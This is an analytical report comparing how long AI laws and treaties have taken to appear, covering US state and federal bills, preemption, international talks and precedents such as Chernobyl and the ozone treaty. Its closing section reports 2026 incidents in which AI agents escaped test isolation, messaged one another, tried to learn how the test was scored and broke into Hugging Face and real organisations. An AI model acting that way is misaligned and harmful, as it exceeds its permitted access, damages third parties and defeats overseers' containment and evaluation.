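New York's RAISE Act, introduced in March 2025, would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to replace much of the text with language close to California's. The amended act requires companies to publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois law, SB 315, is also about disclosure and audits.

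Colorado's AI Act lost most of its content before it took effect. The state passed the act in May 2024 to prevent discrimination by AI in decisions about jobs, housing and loans, and later postponed it. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department sued. Colorado replaced the act in May 2026, before any court had ruled, with one based on notices to consumers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version removed important safety and testing requirements.

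### Congress

Congress has never passed a law that restricts the development of frontier AI. President Biden imposed the first federal duty on frontier developers by executive order on 30 October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make companies report large training runs and safety test results, but it placed no limits on development. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

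In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) described it as the best chance yet for significant federal action, but groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed it. The co-chairs of the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*.

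Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two committees that day. Like the state laws, it applies above 10²⁶ operations, and it is mainly about disclosure and audits. Large developers would publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and outside auditors would check every year that they were following it. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

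The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the training, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court. The penalty for disobeying the order would be up to $10 million per violation per day, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, in *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026).

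Anthropic, which any such law would regulate, has proposed a weaker version of this power. Under its draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains. The judge could refuse a mistaken or politically motivated request, but going to court would take time in an emergency.

Both designs are conditional rules, which take effect only when a danger appears. They could shorten regulatory lag considerably, because Congress would already have passed the law. Leicht doubts that such rules work well in practice, because the condition is either so vague that companies can't tell whether the rule applies to them or so specific that a developer can design a model that just avoids meeting it. Politicians also get little credit for a law that has no effect at first.

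The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give officials 180 days after enactment to write the main regulations, and developers a year to publish their plans and hire auditors. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, the regulations would be due in late August 2027 and the first plans in March 2028, more than 19 months after the bill's introduction. Officials could raise the compute threshold, but only Congress could lower it to cover equally dangerous models built with less compute.

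The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar would directly limit AI development. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two more proposed restrictions. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain the ability to shut down their systems and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophes.

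### After the midterm elections

In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence to be the party's top priorities from the first day, according to The Standard.

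The Democratic majorities are too small to pass laws without Republican help. Ending debate on most bills in the Senate takes 60 votes, so at least four Republicans would have to join the Democrats. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of those voting in each house, so if every member voted, the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trump has ruled out even mandatory licensing, so a ban or a general pause has little chance of becoming law before the next president takes office in January 2029, unless an accident or a shift in public opinion changes Trump's position or his party's.

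Disclosure and audit rules are more likely to pass because some Republicans already support them, but a stronger bill may lose that support. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act, which would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new models. The full text was not out by the end of the month. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

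Every pending bill also lapses when the new Congress opens in January 2027, which will cause further delay because sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely Speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders oppose one because it would take work away from them.

Limits on chip exports could pass sooner. At the end of November, legislators of both parties wanted to attach them to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. HFC limits became American law in a similar way, as part of a spending package. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, which would restrict AI development there but not in the United States.

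### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. It does not limit development or legally require any disclosure.

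Voluntary promises tend to come quickly because courts can't enforce them. Seven AI companies made an earlier set at the White House in July 2023, less than eight months after ChatGPT's release. Voluntary promises can make a law easier to pass. Several developers were already publishing safety plans before California required them, which gave legislators a working model and made it hard for the companies to claim that compliance was impossible. Promises can also delay a law if legislators treat them as a substitute.

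### Preemption

Preemption means that a national law or order overrides state rules, so it restricts regulators instead of developers. In 2025 House Republicans included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a large budget bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Republican legislators tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

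On 11 December 2025 Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which created a group of Justice Department lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some federal broadband money to states whose laws the administration considered "onerous". An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and six months later states were increasingly passing AI laws, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

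The administration has also pressured individual states. In February 2026 the White House wrote to a Republican leader in the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill on safety plans and incident reports written by Doug Fiefia, also a Republican. The bill had cleared a House committee without a dissenting vote but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

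The Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how models are used. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July version of the FRONTIER Act was narrower and would have stopped states from adding new disclosure, audit and incident-reporting duties for frontier developers. Trahan's November outline instead sets a federal minimum and lets stricter state laws stand.

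Supporters of preemption argue that AI companies should follow one set of rules because they operate nationally. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, points to state laws that require websites to verify users' ages while limiting the personal information they may keep for that purpose. He thinks small companies would suffer most (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. That estimate rests on the association's own assumptions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

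Opponents reply that only states have made new rules while Congress has failed to act. In June 2026, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. They warned that companies would use the freeze in court to attack laws it was not meant to cover. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said, according to Keith. Alan Butler, who heads EPIC, would accept a national law that matched the strongest state protections.

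Preemption would delay new rules most if Congress blocked the states without setting strong duties itself. A three-year freeze enacted in early 2027 would last until 2030, while California and New York each needed less than two years from a first bill to a law in force. But preemption could also bring a federal law sooner, because the industry wants it more than anything else from Congress. The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act is stronger than anything in the three state laws, so supporters of restriction might reasonably give up some state disclosure rules to get it. The November outline offers companies much less in return, so they have less reason to support the bill.

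### The intervals compared

The table shows the time since ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and since the first formal proposal. The EU's high-risk rules have no entry in the ChatGPT column because the Commission proposed them before ChatGPT existed. For California, the first proposal is SB 1047.

| Measure | Takes effect | From ChatGPT's release | From first proposal | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
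| Italy's order to OpenAI | March 2023 | 4 months | No new law needed | Halted a service over privacy |
| China's generative AI measures | August 2023 | 8½ months | 4 months | Assessment and registration before public release |
| Biden's executive order | October 2023 | 11 months | No public draft | Reporting, revoked in January 2025 |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | August 2025 | 2 years 8 months | 4 years 3 months | Disclosure and testing |
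| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 3 years 1 month | 1 year 11 months | Disclosure |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 4 years 1 month | 1 year 10 months | Disclosure |
| EU high-risk rules, first group | December 2027 | – | 6 years 7 months | Safety requirements for particular uses |
| US federal law on frontier AI | None | 4 years so far | – | – |

Officials took the three quickest measures under powers they already had, so no legislature had to vote on a new law first.

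## How long international talks on AI have taken

The only legally binding international treaty on AI is a convention that the Council of Europe adopted in May 2024. Two and a half years later, it is still not in force, and it would not limit the training of frontier models even if it were.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Countries outside Europe can join many of its treaties. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) reconstructs the negotiation of the Council's AI treaty from official documents and interviews. The organisation's ministers named AI a priority in July 2019, and that September they set up a committee to study whether a treaty was feasible. The committee recommended a binding treaty in December 2020 and listed its possible contents a year later.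 A second committee took over in January 2022 to write the text.

Some of the delay was deliberate: the European Commission was still negotiating the EU's AI Act and did not want a treaty that conflicted with it, so it slowed the talks until EU governments gave it a mandate in November 2022. Serious negotiations began only in spring 2023, and the text was ready by March 2024. Governments took more than three and a half years to reach serious negotiations and about one year to complete them. The HFC talks also took much longer to reach that stage than to complete it.

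Countries that ratify the convention must make sure that public authorities, and companies working for them, use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess the risks, tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and let people challenge decisions that seriously affect their rights. The convention applies existing rights to AI and creates no new ones.

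To reach agreement, governments gave up most of what would have affected AI developers. The EU wanted the treaty to cover private companies unless a country opted out. The United States would accept binding rules only for the public sector, because Congress had passed no law that gave American negotiators a basis for agreeing to more. Canada, Japan and Britain sided with the United States. The final text lets each country decide how to deal with private companies and requires it to declare its choice when it ratifies. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records the EU's declaration that it will rely on its AI Act, so the treaty adds little for companies in Europe. Companies seem to have expected this outcome, as Hoxtell notes that their attendance at the meetings dropped considerably after the July 2023 draft came out.

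The two sides swapped positions on national security. American officials wanted the treaty to cover it, partly so that governments that abuse human rights could not join without accepting limits on their security services. EU governments regard national security as their own responsibility, so they insisted on an exemption and got one.

Governments also resisted rules on research. The convention exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with people's rights. A developer could therefore train a model of any size without falling under the convention.

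China, India and Russia did not take part in the negotiations. The United States signed on the first day, 5 September 2024, but Hoxtell considers it highly unlikely to ratify under President Trump. The convention will therefore probably not bind the United States or China, the two countries that lead in AI.

By late October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification covers 27 countries but counts as one, and it does not count towards the three because the EU is not a member of the Council. Switzerland is still working towards ratification, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026).

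After the fifth ratification, the treaty takes effect on the first day of the month following a three-month wait. If four more countries ratified on 15 December 2026, it would take effect on 1 April 2027, two years and seven months after it opened for signature. The Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime, which has the same ratification rule, took just as long, from November 2001 to July 2004.

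Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reports the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh's views on why governments sign the convention but don't ratify it. He calls it "expressive hard law", meaning it is binding in form but so far works mainly as a signal. Signing improves a government's reputation, but ratifying can require a vote in parliament, a legal review and new domestic rules. Once in force, the treaty would also set up a conference of its members, which could gradually develop shared expectations about compliance. A signature has some legal weight, because a country that has signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose before deciding whether to ratify.

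### Autonomous weapons

Talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike, have lasted much longer. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons. Its members decided in November 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, and experts first met the following May. The members created a formal expert group in 2016 and agreed on eleven non-binding principles in 2019. In 2023 they asked the group to draft elements of an agreement by the end of 2026.

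The convention has 128 members and decides by consensus, so one country can block any agreement. The members still adopted a protocol in 1995 against lasers designed to blind people, before armies had come to rely on them. The leading military powers are already investing heavily in autonomous weapons and want fewer restrictions on developing them.

Before the November 2026 conference, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. The conference ended on 21 November without agreeing to open them. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that members will instead "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, and that they left open whether it would be binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a legally binding deal in 2026.

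Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she conceded that people could view it positively or negatively. She urged countries to start work the following Monday and seek the strongest text they could get. Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, according to WFTV (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, complained that governments had decided only to talk for a fourteenth year. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, blamed diplomats for being "very slow".

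The critics' reading fits the record better, since the members had already spent three years on a mandate to draft elements of an agreement. But slowness explains less than Meyer suggests. Most countries supported work towards a treaty. The obstacle was that a few powerful countries did not want one, and each of them had a veto in that forum.

Supporters of a ban could take the talks elsewhere, as others have done. When talks under the same convention failed to produce a ban on anti-personnel mines, Canada started a separate process in October 1996, and governments adopted a ban eleven months later. Norway started a similar process for cluster munitions, and governments adopted a ban fifteen months after the first conference in 2007. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty. Both negotiations were fast because they went ahead without the reluctant countries, and the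 mine ban still helped because dozens of other countries had mines to give up. But a treaty on frontier AI without the United States and China would leave out nearly all the leading developers.

### The United States and China

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

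The next agreement came almost two years later. Negotiators discussed AI alongside trade in September 2026 (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Trump and Xi then met in the United States, and on 25 September the White House published a list of outcomes. It included a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with its next meeting due by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. It was not clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

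The White House announced that both leaders would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Beijing described them as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand that the two sides would use the meeting to advance the dialogue. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the dialogue's purposes included preventing misunderstandings, sharing good ways to test advanced models and setting up the direct channel for serious incidents. The day after the meeting, Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

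Bessent described this agreement first as covering "any military decisions" and then as covering "major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The second version could allow a drone to choose a minor target by itself. No written statement from the talks mentions the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so none clarifies which he meant. The Chinese account was more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), citing the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

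Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). On the same trip he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips three days before the leaders met. Bessent said in an interview that the agreement on military AI would not affect competition between the two countries. The next day, activists in Geneva blamed the United States for weakening the text on autonomous weapons.

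Some people have compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. That comparison can support either side, because a treaty banning most nuclear tests followed within two months, but the two governments did not agree to limit long-range missiles until 1972. A channel may help officials contain an accident, and regular talks may build some trust, but neither slows the development of the systems that cause the accidents.

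### The United Nations and WAICO

In September 2024, UN members called for a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. The General Assembly set the terms of both in August 2025. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States opposed. The panel summarises research every year but may not prescribe policy, and its mandate excludes military uses. The dialogue lets governments, companies and others exchange views but cannot adopt binding rules. Sessions are planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

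The panel could still help bring about a treaty, as the IPCC did for climate. Governments adopted the climate convention three and a half years after the IPCC first met. On the same schedule, they would adopt an AI convention around August 2029. The climate convention, however, set no binding limits on emissions.

China has promoted its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in Shanghai in July 2025, and it was founded a year later. China presented it as a way to share the benefits of AI with developing countries and to coordinate national strategies and technical standards. WAICO has no power to stop a company in a member country from training a model.

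None of these instruments limits the development of frontier AI. The table counts from the first official step rather than the first warning.

| Talks | First official step | Latest result | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Ministers make AI a priority, July 2019 | Adoption, May 2024 | 4 years 10 months, then 2½ years so far without entry into force |
| Autonomous weapons | Members take up the subject, November 2013 | Extension of the talks, November 2026 | 13 years, with no agreed rules |
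| United States and China | First official talks, May 2024 | Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | 2 years 4 months |
| UN scientific panel | Members call for a panel, September 2024 | Appointment of its members, February 2026 | 1 year 5 months |
| WAICO | Chinese proposal, July 2025 | Founding, July 2026 | 1 year |

Governments agreed fastest on bodies that meet, advise or pass on information. The Council of Europe's text took more than twice as long as any of these, even though its drafters had removed most of what companies or armies might have opposed.

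### Would a framework convention help?

In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas argue for a global framework convention on AI, to which governments would add protocols on particular dangers as knowledge and political support grew. Such a treaty imposes few obligations on its first members, so more governments can join early. It also gives later negotiators a permanent place to meet and keeps separate initiatives from contradicting one another. The ozone treaties are the most encouraging precedent, since governments adopted the Montreal Protocol only 30 months after the Vienna Convention.

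Maas also co-wrote, with Peter Cihon and Luke Kemp, one of the main warnings against relying on a central treaty body, *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). They accept that a central institution can have more political power than scattered ones and spare governments from attending many overlapping forums. But they consider such institutions slow to build and slow to change. In 1947, around twenty countries negotiated tariff cuts in eight months, whereas the trade talks that opened in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months. A central body is also brittle, because bad design or capture by one group harms the whole system. And governments have to choose between a demanding treaty with few members and a weak one with many. Cihon, Maas and Kemp conclude that a well-designed central regime could be worth having, but that locking in a bad one could be worse than fragmentation.

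The two positions are compatible, since a framework convention is partly meant to avoid these faults by starting small and leaving room for change. But they differ on whether a weak first agreement leads to stronger ones.

So far the record supports the objection. The Council of Europe's negotiators gave up strict rules to attract many members, but the ratifications did not follow. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* takes the treaty's exemptions as a sign that UN talks may not produce a binding treaty at all. Ozone negotiators had the Montreal Protocol within 30 months of adopting the Vienna Convention. The AI convention reached the same age in November 2026, and governments have not begun a similar negotiation on frontier AI. The missing ratifications don't explain this, because the ozone negotiators did not wait for the Vienna Convention to enter into force, which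 it did only in 1988.

A single regional treaty is a limited test of whether starting with a framework convention works, and the scattered alternatives have not produced limits either. Climate negotiators took five years and seven months to get from their convention to the Kyoto Protocol. By that standard, an AI protocol would not be late until the end of 2029. A framework convention can shorten the path to a limit once the main powers want one, as the existing ozone treaty eventually did for HFCs. The United States and China could also agree on limits first and let other countries join later, without waiting for a hundred countries to ratify a treaty.

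## Why some warnings led to law quickly, and whether AI meets the conditions

Governments adopted two treaties within five months of the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, but none after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011. All three accidents involved the same technology, and the same international agency was responsible for it, so comparing them helps show what, besides a frightening event, makes governments act quickly.

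### Nuclear accidents

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. Soviet officials said nothing until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. Fallout reached much of Europe. On 21 May the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which had members on both sides of the Cold War, asked for two agreements, one obliging a country to warn others of an accident and one organising help (IAEA, 1986). Government experts drafted them, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). Governments adopted both on 26 September. The duty to warn entered into force just a month later, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

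The experts could work quickly because the IAEA had already written voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1983 and 1984. The conventions also required little, since neither restricts how a country builds or runs its reactors. The conference rejected attempts to strengthen the duty to warn, and the agency's head, Hans Blix, called the result "the common denominator that was achievable today", according to the Los Angeles Times (1986).

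Rules on reactor safety took much longer. Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994, eight years after Chernobyl. The convention binds its members to a high level of safety but leaves the IAEA's technical standards voluntary (Hibbs 2015, *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards*). Members review one another's reports every three years. Japan reported in 2010 that it had carried out the convention, and the Fukushima accident followed in March 2011.

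Russia and Switzerland then proposed making the IAEA's standards and inspections compulsory, but China, India and the United States rejected this as an intrusion on their sovereignty. In December 2013 Switzerland proposed a narrower amendment that would set safety targets for all reactors. Few countries minded the targets for new reactors. The United States and other countries with old reactors objected that upgrading them would be so expensive or difficult that many would have to close. In February 2015 the members concluded that they could not agree on the amendment (IAEA, 2015) and adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

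The Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania in March 1979 released very little radiation, but about 140,000 people fled. American regulators tightened the rules on operator training and emergency planning, and other countries studied the lessons. Nobody proposed a treaty, because the harm had not crossed a border and American law could deal with the failures. That December the American nuclear industry founded an institute to inspect its own plants and compare their safety. After Chernobyl, operators around the world copied the institute.

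### Landmines and pandemics

The ban on anti-personnel mines did not follow any single disaster. Six non-governmental organisations began a campaign in 1992, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Ottawa Treaty*. The Institute for Policy Studies, an American research group, recounts that in April 1996 India, China and others used the consensus rule in the established weapons talks to weaken a protocol on mines until it had almost no effect. Canada then started a separate process, which included expert meetings in Vienna and Bonn in early 1997, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's website. That December, 14 months after Canada's first conference, 122 countries signed a complete ban.

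Quick agreement among willing countries did not make the ban permanent. Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states, which fear a Russian attack, began to withdraw in 2025, according to the encyclopedia entry *Ottawa Treaty*.

COVID-19 harmed every country, but it did not produce a treaty quickly. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed to negotiate one in December 2021 and adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. The agreement has no means of enforcement, the United States did not take part, and negotiators postponed a dispute over sharing samples of dangerous germs. Governments had argued about where the virus came from, and rich countries had competed for vaccines. After SARS, a much smaller epidemic in 2003, WHO members took about two years to strengthen the existing health regulations.

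| Event | Binding international result | Time | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | None | – | – |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Two conventions, September 1986 | 5 months | Warn other countries and organise help |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Convention on Nuclear Safety, June 1994 | 8 years 2 months | Follow general safety principles |
| Ottawa conference, October 1996 | Signing of the mine ban, December 1997 | 1 year 2 months | Give up a weapon |
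| SARS alert, March 2003 | Revised health regulations, May 2005 | 2 years 2 months | Report outbreaks |
| Fukushima, March 2011 | None | – | – |
| COVID-19 emergency, January 2020 | Pandemic Agreement, May 2025 | 5 years 4 months | Prepare for pandemics and share supplies |

Most of the fast agreements concern information. The exception is the mine ban, which the countries with the largest stocks of mines did not join.

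### Five proposed conditions

The political scientist John Kingdon explains such differences with "policy windows", short periods when an urgent problem, a workable solution and favourable politics coincide. A crisis creates only the first of these, so advocates need a solution and political allies ready before the window closes.

Warning shots are events that make a larger future danger plain without themselves being a global catastrophe. An informal comparison of four of them, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19, found that a treaty is more likely when a trusted international institution already exists, the cause of the harm is clear, the harm crosses borders, the main governments' political interests align, and someone has a solution ready.

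Chernobyl met all five conditions, at least for the modest task of exchanging warnings. Three Mile Island caused no harm across borders, and after COVID-19 governments disputed the cause and pursued different interests. Fukushima also fits the pattern. The institution and the draft amendment existed, but countries with old reactors did not want the amendment.

The mine ban fits these conditions less well. Mines did most of their harm in the countries where armies had laid them, the main military powers opposed a ban, and campaigners succeeded only by negotiating outside the existing institution. A treaty among willing countries therefore seems to need fewer conditions than one that has to include the leading powers.

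The comparison also overstates how ready the solution was in the ozone case. It treats DuPont's profitable alternatives to CFCs as available by the time of the ozone hole, but they were not on sale in quantity until years later. Governments needed a believable prospect of substitutes, which is an easier condition to meet than having a finished product.

### American costs and benefits

Greenhouse gases also cross borders and have well-understood effects, so these conditions do not explain why limits on CFCs came so much sooner. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) attributes the difference mainly to what the United States expected to gain. The table gives the US Environmental Protection Agency's estimates from the time for the United States alone, in billions of 1985 dollars.

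| Who carries out the Montreal Protocol | American benefits | American costs | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the United States | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| All parties | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |

Each dollar spent would return about $65 in benefits if the United States acted alone and $170 if other countries joined. The agency expected more than five million skin cancer deaths by 2165 without controls, and about 200,000 if CFCs were halved. Nobody can forecast deaths that far ahead with confidence, and the total benefit depends on how much weight the analyst gives to distant years. But even if the benefits of acting alone were 50 times smaller, they would still exceed the costs.

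President Reagan's officials were divided on the ozone treaty until a study by his Council of Economic Advisers found that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost. Influential analyses of the Kyoto Protocol predicted that the United States would lose more than it gained even if every party complied. Sunstein claims only that officials believed these analyses, not that the analyses were right.

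Although acting alone would have been a bargain for the United States, it still needed a treaty because other countries' emissions were growing. According to Sunstein's figures, the ozone layer would shrink by 15.7 percent by 2050 without controls, 10.4 percent if only the United States acted, and 1.9 percent under the treaty. By 2100, the losses in the same three cases would be 50, 49 and 1.2 percent. American action alone would therefore have delayed the damage by some decades but prevented hardly any of it by 2100.

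The environmental lawyer Daniel Magraw, responding in the 2008 version of Sunstein's article, objects that it understates large differences between the two problems and that cost-benefit analysis is unreliable. National interest also doesn't fully explain the timing, because the United States had as much to gain from a treaty in 1981 as in 1987, yet Reagan's government did little about CFCs in its first two years. A country's interests can speed up regulation only after its officials recognise them.

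### Trade limits and the logic of joining

The economist Scott Barrett gives more credit to the design of the treaty. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), he argues that an environmental treaty has to get countries to join, make them comply, and still require deep cuts. A treaty can easily do one of these at the expense of the others. Nearly every country joined the 1992 climate convention and complied with it, but it did not require any of them to cut emissions.

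A simple model shows the difficulty. Suppose there are *n* countries. Each can cut its emissions at a cost of *c*, and each country's cut is worth *b* to every country, including itself. A country gains by acting alone if *b* > *c*. If instead

*b* < *c* < *nb*,

all of them would be better off if all made the cut, but each would do better still by leaving it to the others. This is the prisoner's dilemma. On the EPA's figures the United States did not face it over ozone, because its own benefits exceeded its costs. Many other countries expected less, especially poorer ones.

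The Montreal Protocol changed their calculation by restricting trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside. Let *t* be the loss to an outsider from being cut off from one member, and *k* the number of other countries that have joined. Joining now pays if

*b* + *tk* > *c*.

In an example with ten countries, where *b* = 1, *c* = 4 and *t* = 0.7, a country that cuts alone loses 3. If four others have joined, joining saves it 2.8 in lost trade, slightly less than the 3 it loses by cutting. If five have joined, it saves 3.5, so it joins too. Each new member increases the trade that the remaining countries lose by staying out. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes a tipping point of this kind, after which countries had little choice but to join the ozone treaty.

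Trade limits therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, as *Earth stewardship* explains. The example has two stable outcomes: all ten countries join, or none does. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) concludes that linking trade to a global problem creates, at best, a coordination game. Some countries must still move first, and the United States had its own reasons to do so on ozone.

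A threat works only if other countries believe it. Members of the ozone treaty had good reason to restrict trade with non-members, because otherwise CFC production would have moved to those countries. By Barrett's account, the threat worked without being carried out. Barrett also describes a 2003 trade dispute in which the European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including Florida citrus, in response to illegal American tariffs on steel. President Bush dropped the steel tariffs before the European ones began.

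The same approach is harder to apply to carbon dioxide, because producers of almost everything use fossil energy. A government would have to work out how each imported product was made, since two identical products from the same country can have very different emissions. Barrett also warns that threats usually become less believable as they become more severe.

The two explanations are compatible, because Sunstein's accounts for why the United States led and Barrett's for why so many other countries followed. Barrett calls the starting conditions for ozone unusually favourable: the damage harmed every country, the costs were modest, and the companies that made CFCs were best placed to make the replacements.

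### The AI incidents of 2026

Some recent AI events might count as warning shots. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long computer tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out during a test of their hacking ability.

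METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests since April. One model had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic reported a fourth incident in September. Later that month OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also probed American government websites.

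The incidents are stronger evidence than a written warning because they show that agents can escape a test and attack real computers on a large scale, but they caused little lasting damage. People could also find the errors in the Anthropic tests reassuring, and conclude that careful engineers could have prevented the break-ins without any limit on the models.

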